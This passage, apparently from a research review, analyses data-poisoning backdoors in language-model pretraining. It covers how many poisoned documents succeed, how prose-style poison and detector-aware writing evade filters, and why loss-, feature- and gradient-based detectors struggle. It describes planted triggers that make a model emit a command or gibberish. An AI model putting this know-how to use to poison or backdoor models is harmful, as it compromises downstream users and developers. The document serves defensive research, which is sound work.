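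| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The alarming 92.7% result took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues list 50,000 documents for a poison rate of 0.01%, so 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Souly and colleagues needed far less for their gibberish attack, which used about 1/2,000 as many documents and 1/240 as much text.

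Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison on the largest model, using the weaker rare-string trigger and one training run per amount. The share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 tries was 20.0% at the full 0.1% poisoning rate, 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The researchers attribute the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance. The 1.4% is about 14 of roughly 1,000 prompts, and the success rate for a single try was 0.07%. The model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor had survived. In five other runs, covering all three model sizes, 250 poisoned documents had no effect after post-training.

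The 2,500 documents were short, so counting documents can also mislead. They held about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It isn't clear whether a long poisoned document should count for more than a short one.

The agent experiments don't settle whether the required count is constant. Hu and colleagues also tested 50,000 rare-string documents in smaller models with proportionally smaller datasets. Success over 32 tries was 0.6% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 20.8% for the one with 1.7 billion, compared with the 0.8% for 4 billion. The 20.8% is higher than the success rate in any of the three runs where a model of the same size received ten times as many poisoned documents. Results vary too erratically for single runs to show how the required count depends on model size or any other factor.

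A low success rate after post-training is also ambiguous, since the backdoor may never have formed or post-training may have removed it. Testing the model before post-training doesn't show which happened, because the model can't yet work in the agent's format. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, supervised fine-tuning on clean data raised average success over 32 tries from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0%.

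At a fixed rate, how the poisoned documents were written mattered more than anything else Hu and colleagues varied. The results above come from ordinary prose that states the link between trigger and command as fact. In the largest model, this prose achieved 92.7%, while example conversations that demonstrated the behavior achieved only 3.2%. This makes defense harder, because a filter can look for misplaced chat transcripts much more easily than for a false statement in a normal-looking document.

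### Do larger models remember more?

In the agent experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor through post-training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over a competitor, with no trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

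At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretraining shifted this preference by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

These results also contain evidence about counts that Graf and colleagues don't discuss. Because the larger models trained on more data, the same rate gave them more poison. Multiplying each rate by the size of the dataset makes it possible to compare models that received nearly equal amounts:

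| Poisoned tokens (calculated) | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

In each pair, the larger model had a poison rate about ten times lower, yet pretraining shifted its preference by nearly as much or slightly more. As with the gibberish backdoor, the amount of poison predicts the effect much better than the rate does, even though this poison had no trigger. After fine-tuning, the shifts are no longer similar, and the larger model has lost more of its shift. The shifts of one or two points are too small to mean much because each pair of companies had only 20 held-out comparisons.

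Model size may have had opposite effects in the two studies because the sizes overlap only slightly or because the post-training differed, but a likelier explanation is that only one of the attacks used a trigger. Clean fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where a general preference shows up. A backdoor affects answers only when the trigger is present, so clean fine-tuning should do little to change those answers. If that is right, defenders shouldn't expect the forgetting that Graf and colleagues observed to extend to backdoors. This explanation is a guess that neither study tests.

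### Does theory explain a constant count?

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyze a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data consists of two classes of points, each a Gaussian cloud. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in some direction v, and labels them as the other class. Here v is the trigger and α is its strength: a large α is effective but easy to notice. The learner is a single artificial neuron,

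$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

whose sign gives the predicted class. The question is how strong the trigger has to be when the attacker can poison only a small fraction of the data.

If β is zero, the neuron is a linear classifier and can't develop a feature of its own. Training tilts its weights w toward the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A test point with the trigger is shifted by α in the same direction, so the push toward the wrong class is proportional to πα². To keep that push constant while π shrinks, the attacker needs

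$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

A neuron that learns features can align u with the trigger and use the squared term as a trigger detector. Training sets the strength of this detector, β, in proportion to πα². A triggered point then adds another factor of α² because the neuron squares the shift, so the push is proportional to πα⁴, and the attacker needs only

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

An attacker with 10,000 times less poison needs a trigger 100 times as strong against a linear model, but only 10 times as strong against a feature-learning model. In both cases, accuracy on clean data falls too little to serve as a warning. Seddik and Seddik confirmed the two exponents relating trigger strength to the amount of poison on synthetic data and on pairs of image classes, at poison fractions of 1% and above. A network that learns its own features can build one specifically for the trigger, which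 helps explain why rare poison can be so effective.

Seddik and Seddik present this as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count in language models. That claims too much. Suppose n of N training examples are poisoned, so that π = n/N. Holding the push constant then means

$$n \propto \frac{N}{\alpha^4}$$

With a trigger of fixed strength, the required number of poisoned documents grows in proportion to the dataset, so it stays a constant percentage. To keep the number constant from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the trigger would have to become about 2.6 times as strong (6.6 times for a linear model), but Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout.

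The mismatch probably arises because the theory describes the best fit to unlimited data, where only proportions matter, while one-pass pretraining takes a limited number of steps and never reaches that fit. The model also keeps much of what it learned from a poisoned document while it trains on the clean ones that follow. Under the gradient-step hypothesis, this could explain why the count is constant, but nobody has yet developed the hypothesis into a theory that predicts a count of 250. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite samples to future work.

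### What a constant count means for a detector

Suppose an attack needs n poisoned documents in the training data, and a detector with recall r removes poisoned documents before they can affect the model. If the attacker supplies m documents, an average of m(1 − r) get through. The attack therefore needs

$$m = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

With n = 250, 90% recall raises the requirement to 2,500 documents, 99% to 25,000 and 99.9% to 250,000. The formula doesn't include corpus size, so a developer who doubles the training data gains no protection, and the attacker gets more places to put poison.

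Even a mediocre detector would help against an attacker who supplies 250 documents. A detector with 60% recall would leave about 100, and attacks with 100 documents failed in every configuration that Souly and colleagues tried. But an attacker who expects a detector can write more documents. If the attacker supplies 10,000, the defender needs 99% recall to leave only 100. Attackers have to supply extra documents in any case, because Graf and colleagues estimate that crawling and ordinary filtering discard most injected text.

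The formula treats every poisoned document as equally likely to be caught, which favors the defender. If the detector is public, an attacker can test documents against it and post only those that pass. Recall on those documents may be close to zero even if it was 99% on a standard benchmark, and then the attacker needs hardly more than 250 documents. The formula should therefore use recall on poison written to evade the detector.

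The formula also assumes that removing half of the poison removes half of its effect. In the Pythia experiments, the model learned more from each poisoned sequence when fewer of them shared a batch, so removing some of the poisoned sequences from a batch that contains many could weaken the attack less than the formula predicts.

Repeated data could lower the number of documents an attacker needs. Some Olmo 3 pages appear seven times in the training mix, so 36 poisoned pages that seem to be of excellent quality would produce about 250 exposures. Seven exposures to one document may not teach a backdoor as well as seven different documents do, but ordinary text loses little of its training value over the first few repetitions.

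The same detector is much more useful against backdoors that need more poison. If an agent backdoor requires 500,000 documents, a recall of 90% means the attacker must supply 5 million. If the attacker supplies only 500,000, a recall of 99.5% leaves 2,500, the number with which Hu and colleagues got a 1.4% success rate over 32 tries.

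## What can training loss reveal when each document is seen once?

To catch 99% of poisoned documents, a detector needs a measurement that differs between poisoned and clean ones. Defenses for image classifiers mostly use training loss, which a pretraining run already calculates for every document. A defender could use it in five ways: follow one document's loss each time the model trains on it, check a document's loss the first time the model trains on it, track the loss across many documents that share a pattern, recompute the loss on stored documents with other versions of the model, or monitor the average loss on held-out text.

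### One document over time

ABL selects images whose losses fall unusually fast over 20 epochs, and ASD measures how much each image's loss falls during a trial epoch. In single-epoch pretraining, each document has only one loss value, which can't show how fast its loss is falling.

In single-epoch pretraining, the computer calculates the loss on a document before it updates the parameters, so the loss reflects what the model learned from earlier documents, not from this one. In ABL, by contrast, a low loss on an image means that the model has already trained on that image and many others with the same trigger.

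### The loss at first encounter

A document's first loss measures how well the earlier data prepared the model to predict it. This loss varies widely for reasons unrelated to poison. Random characters are hard to predict, so their loss is high. License texts and cookie notices appear on many websites in nearly the same words, so their loss is low. Ordinary prose falls in between, and a poisoned document can belong to any of these groups.

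The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues must have had very high losses. Each contained 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict such tokens better than chance, so even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly has an average loss of at least ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2 on them (calculated), if it uses this vocabulary. By comparison, the loss on held-out text was 2.58 at the end of the *OPEN-1B* run. The loss on random output therefore stays far above ABL's threshold of 0.5, which depends on each poisoned example having one right answer, as an image has one label.

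Filtering out documents with high loss would remove these but miss the ones that Hu and colleagues wrote for their agent backdoor. Those stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, so their losses were presumably not unusually high.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows how badly a filter can fail when it flags the wrong end of the perplexity range. The attack hides a backdoor in training data that supposedly improves a model's benchmark scores. The researchers scored the inputs with GPT-2, an old language model, which gives a rough estimate of a model's loss when it first sees them. They measured how well a filter for high perplexity separated poisoned inputs from clean ones using AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

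| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught at a false positive rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval Sentiment (tweets) | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject (harmless requests that models may refuse) | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

The poisoned inputs were easier to predict than the clean ones, so the filter mostly flagged clean text. Flagging low perplexity instead would have worked well on the tweets and the requests, but a defender would have to know in advance to flag low perplexity rather than high. Even then, a single cutoff would fail on a mixed corpus. The poisoned tweets had a higher median perplexity than the clean exam questions, so a cutoff low enough to keep most of the exam questions would also miss most of the poisoned tweets.

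### Finding 250 documents among millions

A model trained on 260 billion tokens, like the largest one in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, would take 130,000 steps with batches of 2 million tokens. The batch size is an assumption, and the figures in this example are calculated. If an attacker has planted 250 documents, scattered at random, one turns up about every 520 steps.

ABL isolates the 1% of the data with the lowest loss. Here that would be 2.6 billion tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents contain 420,000 tokens. Even if the isolated set included every poisoned document, more than 99.98% of it would be clean. Li and colleagues isolated one example for every ten poisoned ones. To keep that ratio, the developer would have to isolate just 25 of about 155 million documents, and nearly all 25 would have to be poisoned.

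Unlearning 2.6 billion tokens of mostly clean text would probably damage the model. Discarding them before training would do much less harm, because a corpus can lose 1% of its text with little effect. But discarding text helps only if it contains the poison. Gibberish would be among the documents with the highest loss and copied boilerplate among those with the lowest, but poison in ordinary prose would be in neither group.

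The average loss of each batch, which developers routinely monitor, is even less useful. A 1,680-token document makes up 0.084% of the batch. If its loss were 10 points higher than that of the surrounding text, the batch average would rise by less than 0.01.

### A pattern across many documents

A backdoor depends on something that many documents share, so a defender could follow the shared pattern instead of a single document. Suppose the poisoned documents x₁, x₂, … arrive at steps t₁, t₂, …. By the time the model reaches document number k, it has already trained on k − 1 others like it. If it is learning the backdoor, later poisoned documents should be easier to predict than earlier ones. All text becomes easier to predict during a run, so the defender has to subtract the loss c of comparable clean text at the same step:

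$$e_k = \ell(x_k;\theta_{t_k}) - c(t_k)$$

If e falls as k rises, the model is learning something that these documents have in common.

Single-epoch training provides all the numbers for this calculation, and there is good reason to expect the loss on the gibberish tokens to fall as the model sees more poisoned documents. Attack success grows with the number of poisoned documents seen, and in Souly and colleagues' runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of every size acquired the backdoor at about the same point. A model that has started to produce gibberish after the trigger must be giving gibberish a higher probability there, so its loss on those tokens should be lower in the next poisoned document.

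No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published the loss on poisoned documents during pretraining. Souly and colleagues report attack success instead. Halder and colleagues came closest by evaluating each poisoned model every 500 steps on held-out poisoned text as well as clean text, but their scaling plots use only the clean text. They may therefore have measured the loss on poisoned text without publishing it.

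The best indirect evidence comes from research on how models learn facts. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote 120 passages about invented people, places and events. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted the passages into the normal data. The models saw 40 passages ten times verbatim, 40 ten times in different wordings, and 40 once, with repeats 100 steps apart. After every step, the researchers measured the log probability of short phrases that completed statements from the passages.

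The log probability rose soon after each exposure, then fell partway back. Over ten exposures, these small gains added up. The model also learned from the reworded passages, and predicted paraphrased statements almost as well as the original sentences. This matters for a defender because an attacker's documents can make one another easier to predict if they teach the same association, even in different words.

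For the 7-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of steps after a document erased roughly a fifth of the gain from it. From this trend, they estimated that the gain would disappear after between 72 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens (converted from their logarithms), depending on the type of test and the stage of pretraining. In the worked example, poisoned documents are only about a billion tokens apart, so most of the gain from one should remain when the next arrives. For 250 documents in Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token mix, the average gap would be about 24 billion tokens, which is still below the lowest estimate.

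These estimates are uncertain because Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated by a factor of at least ten. The estimated limit also dropped to between 1.7 and 8.7 billion tokens when batches were one-sixteenth the size. A model may also retain a backdoor longer than a fact, because clean text rarely corrects the backdoor.

The stage of training could also distort the curve. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) took OLMo models from different points in pretraining and trained them further on biomedical abstracts mixed with passages from the same invented collection. Models from later in pretraining learned less of the new material and forgot more of what they knew. Chang and colleagues continued training on the original kind of data and found no such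 decline in how much a model gained from each exposure, which fits the poisoning results for Pythia. The switch to a new domain may explain the difference. If Kim and colleagues' result applies to ordinary pretraining, poisoned documents that arrive late would lower the loss less than early ones, and the curve would flatten even while the attack continued.

Loss can show traces of training that are too weak to affect behavior. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another. They looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but could no longer answer any test question about it. In the median case, the statement still had 69% of its log-probability gain from training. This was fine-tuning with many steps per fact,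 so the percentage won't carry over to pretraining. But a defender might be able to use loss to detect a backdoor before it starts to work, or after it has stopped appearing in tests.

The main difficulty is knowing which documents to group together. O'Neill and colleagues knew which statement to test, and Chang and colleagues knew which phrases to measure, but a pretraining team would have to guess the pattern. It could group documents by rare phrases, but a large corpus contains a vast number of these. Many harmless ones, such as a new product's name, a common error message or a forum user's signature, also become easier to predict as the model sees more of them, so falling loss does not by itself indicate an attack. The trigger may also be ordinary text rather than a rare phrase, as in some of the agent experiments.

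Averaging over whole documents would also hide much of the fall in loss. In the gibberish documents, a model can expect more random tokens once it has seen a few, even if it has never learned the backdoor, so learning the backdoor should make only the first tokens after the trigger much easier to predict. If the loss on each of 20 tokens fell by 5 points, the average over a 1,680-token document would fall by only 0.06. A defender would therefore have to store losses for individual tokens or short passages.

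### Scoring documents again

A defender can track a document's loss even if training uses the document only once. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, and running a stored document through several of them produces a short loss trajectory. Each score requires an extra calculation. This method is the closest equivalent of the meta-split that Gao and colleagues use in ASD.

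The equivalence depends on what happens between the two measurements. Consider a single step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η on a batch of B equally long documents. To a first approximation, the loss of document i falls by

$$\ell(x_i;\theta)-\ell(x_i;\theta') \approx \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla\ell(x_i;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(x_j;\theta)$$

Each term in the sum measures how much training on document j helps the model predict document i. During ASD's trial epoch on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poison rate, the model trains on 2,500 poisoned images that produce similar updates, so their losses fall together. A pretraining step usually contains at most one poisoned document. That document's only large term is the one for training on itself, and every clean document has such a term too.

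Measurements from pretraining fit this reasoning. Chang and colleagues found that the first exposure to a passage produced the largest gain and that later gains were roughly constant. The immediate drop in loss would therefore indicate that a document is new to the model, but any page with unfamiliar facts is also new to it.

A before-and-after comparison of a document's loss also depends on when the second measurement is taken. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and replaced entire batches at nine points in the run. The loss on an inserted batch reached its minimum about 25 steps after the model trained on it. They suspect the delay comes from the optimizer's momentum, which spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps. The loss then rose back to the level of a comparable model that had never seen the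 batch. A defender who re-scored documents thousands of steps later would therefore find little left of what the model had learned from a typical one.

Forgetting could help a defender because the trace of an ordinary document fades, while further poisoned documents keep reinforcing the backdoor. The defender could compare checkpoints far enough apart for several poisoned documents to fall between them. In the worked example, the model sees about two poisoned documents in 1,000 steps and 25 in a tenth of the run. Two checkpoints from before the model trained on the document being examined would be even better. Any drop in that document's loss would then come entirely from other documents, so the defender could look for a shared pattern without having to guess what it was.

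Nobody appears to have tried this on pretraining poison. Its obvious weakness is that the model learns a great deal about many subjects over a tenth of a run, so pages about an event covered by hundreds of newspapers would become easier to predict for the same reason that poisoned pages do. Comparing each document with similar ones would remove some of this effect, but a detector still couldn't distinguish a planted association from a popular one by loss alone.

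A related method works only when poison is concentrated. *PoTS* (2025) proposes that an auditor check individual training steps against the previous checkpoint to catch a dishonest trainer. In most of the models tested, the method could detect an attack once poisoned samples made up 10% of a training step. With batches of 2 million tokens, that would mean about 120 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens in the same step, whereas an attacker who can only post pages on the web will usually have just one poisoned document in a step.

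### The average loss on clean text

If poison made the whole model worse, a developer could notice it without examining any documents. Halder and colleagues measured this damage by training pairs of models that differed only in the poison. Their models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poisoned text consisted of chat exchanges in which a trigger led to either random characters or French. For a poison rate ε, they compared the perplexities P of the two models on clean text:

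$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The constant C and the exponent a changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than most backdoor research because they were studying general damage rather than attack success.

Extending the formula to a realistic backdoor takes a large leap. In the worked example the poison rate is about 0.00016%, which is 6,200 times lower than 1%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% poison raised perplexity by 5%. The prediction for the lower rate then depends almost entirely on the exponent:

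| Exponent a | Predicted rise in perplexity at a 0.00016% poison rate (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0.0008% |
| 2 | 0.0000001% |

All three exponents have some theoretical basis. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective is smooth and the clean model has reached its best fit, the damage normally grows with the square of the poison rate. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, so one of these conditions must not hold in real pretraining. They also analyze a simplified regression model in which rare examples carry much of the information. For one setting of this model, the exponent is 1 if every feature has plenty of data and 0.5 if each feature appears in only a few examples.

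The difference arises because, with plenty of data, poison shifts every feature only slightly and clean examples outweigh it. With little data, poison occasionally makes a large change to a feature that has hardly any clean evidence. A backdoor's rare trigger is such a feature. Halder and colleagues warn that their law may not hold at arbitrarily small poison rates, and that the exponent may change as the rate approaches zero. They leave experiments at small rates to future work.

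Even the most favorable prediction would be hard to use. The formula compares a poisoned model with an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, and a developer who could train the clean model would already have clean data. Without that data, the developer would have to forecast the clean model's loss with an error of less than 0.1%.

Experiments with much more poison support this pessimism. Hu and colleagues trained a clean model of each size and found that it was no more capable than the poisoned models at any stage, even though the poisoned models had a poison rate of 0.1%, about 600 times that of the worked example. Bordt and Pawelczyk changed 1.8% of their training data for ten simultaneous experiments, including two working backdoors, and saw only a minimal effect on the model's overall performance.

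### What repetition brings back

When developers repeat part of their data and record which document produced each loss, they get a short loss trajectory for each repeated document, often three to eight values. Li and colleagues used 10 or 20 epochs, but fewer may be enough. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also ranked examples by the loss on their outputs after two epochs of fine-tuning on poisoned data. On all three datasets, a poisoned example had a lower loss than a clean one in at least 97% of random pairs. ABL is designed to detect this pattern, and a filter for high loss again caught almost none of the poison.

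Pretraining is a harder case, because poison is much rarer and the two visits to a page may be hundreds of billions of tokens apart. But the long gap may make the comparison cleaner. If the model has forgotten most of what it learned from an ordinary page by the second visit, the loss on that page will have fallen only through general improvement. The loss on a poisoned page will also have fallen because the model trained on other poisoned pages in between. A few repetitions of a text seem to have only a small effect of their own. When Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers into the training data, four copies raised scores on those questions by about one percentage point and 144 copies raised them by 19.

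Repetition also adds points to the loss curve for a shared pattern and gives a defender more natural times to re-score documents. It adds no information to the loss at first encounter and little to the average loss on clean text.

By the time the developer can measure a document's second loss, however, the model has usually trained on all the poisoned documents once. If 250 documents are enough to plant the backdoor, the model may already have it when the second pass starts. The developer could still drop the suspicious pages from later passes, but would also have to make the model unlearn the backdoor or restart from an earlier checkpoint. An attacker can also avoid the comparison by writing pages good enough to pass the quality filter but not good enough for the developer to repeat.

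## Can features or gradients identify poisoned documents instead?

A loss value reduces what a model computes about a document to one number. A defender could instead examine the document's features, which are the network's internal representation of it, or its gradient, which describes how training on the document would change the parameters. Training already produces both, and a detector can use them after the model processes the document once. Researchers have built many backdoor detectors that use features or gradients, but nearly all are for labeled data.

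### Outliers within a class

The oldest feature methods search for a group of odd examples among those with the same label. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in some pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The network recognizes real birds by their appearance and the poisoned planes by the pixel. Because the pixel alone predicts the label, training amplifies its effect on the network's features. The features of the poisoned pictures then move away from those of real birds in a common direction.

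Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for this direction. They train a network on the suspect data, collect the features R(x) of every image in a class, and subtract the class average R̄. They then find the direction v in which the results vary most and give each image the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model. The number of images deleted is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of how many are poisoned, so the defense requires such an estimate.

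Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In 14 of the 16 main experiments, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after the deletion, and the retrained network responded to the trigger barely more often than one trained on clean data. The method failed on raw pixels, so it depends on a network that has already learned the trigger.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) divides the features of each class into two clusters. Even a clean class gets split in two, so a second test is needed to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. The simplest test compares the clusters' sizes, because a clean class splits about evenly while a poisoned class splits into a large cluster and a small one. A slower test retrains the network without one cluster and checks whether the new network assigns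 those examples to a different class. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and movie reviews, poisoned examples landed in a separate cluster from the clean ones more than 99% of the time.

### Web text has no classes to search

Both methods rely on training labels to form the groups they search, as Connor and Emanuele (2022) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*. Unlabeled data doesn't have any. A defender could treat the next token as the label, since that is what a language model predicts, but the poison would then be spread very thin. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens has 1.3 million positions per "class" on average. The 250 documents in the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues contained about 160,000 random tokens, or less than one per class. A backdoor with a fixed output, such as one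 particular command, would be more concentrated, but 250 occurrences would still be only 0.02% of an average class. (These figures are calculated.)

Tran and colleagues prove a condition that shows why the share matters. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, μ_D and μ_W the average features of its clean and poisoned examples, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Their method removes nearly all of the poison if

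$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

A small group contributes little to the overall variance, so it has to lie far from the rest before the direction v points toward it. To meet the paper's condition for detection, the clean and poisoned averages must be 11σ apart at a poisoned share of 5% and about 175σ apart at 0.02%. If the defender treats 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, as a single class, the distance rises to about 1,900σ (all calculated). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the best constant, so detection may succeed at smaller distances. With any constant, though, the distance grows as the share shrinks. In a web crawl, the direction of greatest variation would more likely separate English from Chinese, or prose from code, than poisoned documents from clean ones.

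Sorting documents by topic first would help against a careless attacker. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into one group of 10,000, they would make up 2.5% of it, only half the lowest share that Tran and colleagues tested. An attacker who wrote about many topics would put only a few documents in each group. Activation clustering also has a problem with these groups because pages on any topic already fall into subtopics of unequal size.

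Experiments on unlabeled images support this pessimism. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) adapted existing detectors to self-supervised learning, and each found fewer than 26% of the poisoned images on average across several attacks. Feature-based methods also did worse when a network started from pretrained parameters than when it was trained from scratch, because poisoned images stood out less in its features.

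Their own method, ASSET, creates a difference in loss between clean and poisoned images instead of relying on one to arise during training. It trains a model to have a low loss on a small set of trusted images and a high loss on suspicious ones. Clean images resemble the trusted ones, so their loss stays low while the loss on poisoned images rises. ASSET needs no labels and found far more poison than the adapted methods. But the trusted set has to resemble the clean data, which is easy to arrange for a few kinds of image and much harder for a web crawl, where many legitimate pages are unlike anything in a small trusted set.

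Poison may be easier to detect in language models than these image results suggest. Self-supervised image training gives a network little reason to represent a trigger, which is why DBD could use such training as a defense. Next-token prediction gives a model more reason to represent the trigger, because the trigger helps predict the text that follows. The features just after the trigger may therefore be distinctive, though averaging them over a whole document would lose most of the effect.

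### What a document teaches

Gradients offer a more direct approach. The dot product of two documents' gradients shows how much training on one helps the model predict the other, so a defender who has an example of a bad behavior can use gradients to look for the training documents that taught the behavior. Research on this problem is called training data attribution.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, developed a version that works during pretraining. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among the participants by averaging how much each one adds to every possible group of the others. For training data, an exact calculation would require retraining the model on a huge number of subsets. Wang and colleagues avoid this by looking at one training step at a time. A single step changes the parameters so little that the effects of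 the documents in a batch roughly add up, and each document's share of the improvement becomes a simple product. The value of document z is the sum of these products over all steps whose batch B_t contains it:

$$\phi(z)\approx\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{val}};\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, θ_t the parameters, and z_val a validation example that represents what the defender cares about. A positive value means that z helped the model predict z_val. In single-epoch training, each document appears once and the sum has only one term, so the method loses nothing essential.

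A more exact second-order version adds a term for interactions within a batch, so near-copies of a document in the same batch share the credit. On GPT-2, the simple formula estimated the effect of a step with less than 10% error, and the second-order version with less than 4%.

The naive way to calculate these products is very slow, because the computer has to build a separate gradient for every document, each as large as the model. Wang and colleagues found a shortcut. In a simple layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of two much smaller vectors: the layer's input a and the error signal g that comes back through it. The dot product of two such gradients is

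$$(a_1\cdot a_2)\,(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

so the full gradients never have to exist. They measured the runtime on one A100 processor. The first-order version ran at close to the speed of ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times as fast as the naive calculation. The speed requires enough memory to process the validation example along with the batch, and the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, which Wang and colleagues use as a stand-in for the more complicated optimizers that language model developers prefer.

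In their main test of data quality, Wang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and used the Pile's validation set as the validation examples. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values, even though the Pile's creators had already filtered the collection several times. Many of these texts were low-quality, although some may only have differed from the validation set. When Wang and colleagues removed every text with a negative value and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

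This is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't test for backdoors. The validation set was ordinary text, and a backdoor by design leaves the model's behavior on ordinary text unchanged. A poisoned document that is mostly good prose could even have a positive value. If poisoned documents had negative values as often as other documents, deleting 16% of the corpus would leave 210 of the 250 poisoned documents (calculated).

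The validation example would have to contain the trigger followed by the harmful behavior to give poisoned documents a high score, but only the attacker has such examples. Chen and colleagues made this objection in 2018 to defenses that judge data by its effect on a model's performance. A defender who guesses the behavior but not the trigger can use examples of the behavior alone. If the behavior is switching to German, those examples would be ordinary German text, and the many unpoisoned German pages in the corpus would presumably score highest.

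The defender must also choose the validation examples before training, because the method calculates its scores during training. For validation examples found afterward, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints.

### Gradient filters without a trigger

Some recent filters try to do without a triggered example. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine the shape of each example's gradient. They take the gradient of the model's last layer, which turns features into token probabilities, and calculate the strengths σ₁, …, σ₁₆ of its 16 strongest directions. After dividing each by their sum to get shares p_j, they compute the normalized entropy

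$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

This value is near 0 when a single direction dominates and reaches 1 when all 16 are equally strong. They argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, whereas a poisoned one has to teach the normal task and the response to the trigger together, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on four question-answering datasets with four types of attack. At a 10% poison rate, GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and attack success fell to zero. It also caught all the poison at rates from 1% to 90%. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. The published scores imply that more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean on one dataset, and at most a few percent on the other three. A pretraining team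 could tolerate either result, because even in the worst case the filter removed only about 10% of the clean examples, and developers already discard a far larger share of web text.

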